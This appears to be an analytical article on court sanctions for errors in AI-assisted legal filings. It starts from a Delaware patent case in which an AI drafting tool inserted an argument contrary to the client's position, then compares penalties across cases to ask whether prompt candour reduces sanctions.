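*Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (Choe-Groves, No. 24-321), a patent case in Delaware's federal court, involved a plaintiff's lawyer who found his own mistake. During claim construction, when the judge decides what the words of a patent mean, he used an AI system called Strongsuit to outline his reply brief, pull helpful statements from a deposition and write a first draft. He edited the draft by jumping between sections and missed a one-page section that proposed a different meaning from the one his client had argued for all along.

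When he discovered this, he told his opponents and suggested correcting the brief with footnotes. The parties then wrote to the court together. Two sections had ended up with the wrong meaning, and the plaintiff withdrew a third because its errors were more pervasive. The defendants also had to withdraw their answer to that section, so they had wasted time on an argument the plaintiff never meant to make.

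A citation checker would not have flagged this error, because the lawyer told the court that all the law he cited was authentic. A reviewer could have found it by comparing the draft with the client's earlier filings. The recheck after an error should therefore cover the client's stated position as well as the sources.

The lawyer argued that he had not breached Rule 11 and compared his mistake to taking a position that the court later rejects. That comparison is weak because a lawyer who takes a losing position intends to take it. On 20 August 2026, Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves declined to sanction him. She noted that he took full responsibility, was not evasive and disclosed the errors quickly. She warned that further AI mistakes in the case might lead to sanctions.

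### Does prompt candour reduce sanctions?

Judges often give candour as a reason for leniency. Choe-Groves contrasted the lawyer in her case with those in *Mata*, and Will gave Rollo credit for eventually accepting responsibility. These explanations are direct evidence that candour matters to judges, but they don't show how much it reduces the penalty, and the penalties themselves are harder to interpret.

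| Case | What the lawyer did after the error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Disruptive Resources* | Found and disclosed it himself | None, with a warning |
| *Hill v. Foundation Media* | Answered the judge's questions | None |
| *Leiske* | Corrected part of it and deflected blame, then apologised | $2,500 |
| *Lexos* (Seth) | Took all the blame | $5,000, loss of permission to appear, self-report |
| *LNU* | Called the false cases typing errors | $2,500 and a six-month suspension for each lawyer |
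| *Couvrette* | Fixed two false cases and left others | Claims dismissed |
| *Flycatcher* | Filed more false citations after warnings | Default judgment against the client, $38,877.59 in fees |

Sullivan & Cromwell is not in the table because the April reports of its letter record no decision on sanctions.

The worst penalties went to lawyers who denied the problem, fixed only part of it or repeated it. But the lawyers' original errors also differed. The error in *Disruptive Resources* was a wrong argument based on real law, and Choe-Groves was lenient partly for that reason. In *Flycatcher*, nearly a quarter of the cases were false. Lawyers who made small errors may also find it easier to be candid, which would make candour look more effective than it is.

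Comparing lawyers who signed the same brief removes some of these differences. In *Lexos*, Cooper, who expressed remorse, paid less than Joe and Kula, who did not. In the Delaware case that Keckley reports, local counsel took responsibility and was the only one of the three lawyers not fined. Both comparisons suggest that candour helps, but the lawyers' roles also differed, and Seth received the heaviest penalty in *Lexos* despite accepting all the blame.

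The number of cases is also very small. Two lawyers in the table cooperated and paid nothing, but if judges fined half of all cooperative lawyers, two of them would both avoid a fine a quarter of the time by chance. Published decisions probably leave out many of the best outcomes, because a judge who receives a prompt and complete correction may accept it without writing a decision. In that respect, the cases may understate the benefit of candour.

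A researcher could get a better estimate by sorting several hundred decisions by the number and kind of errors, who found them, how quickly the lawyer fully corrected them, and whether the judge had warned the lawyer before. This would make it easier to compare lawyers who made similar errors but responded differently.

Rule 3.3 doesn't permit a lawyer to stay silent about her own material error, however unlikely anyone else is to discover it. Silence is usually a poor financial risk too, even though opponents often fail to notice false cases, as they did in *Noland*. If she expects to lose $2,500 by disclosing the error and $40,000 if someone later finds that she hid it, silence is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is below about 6%.
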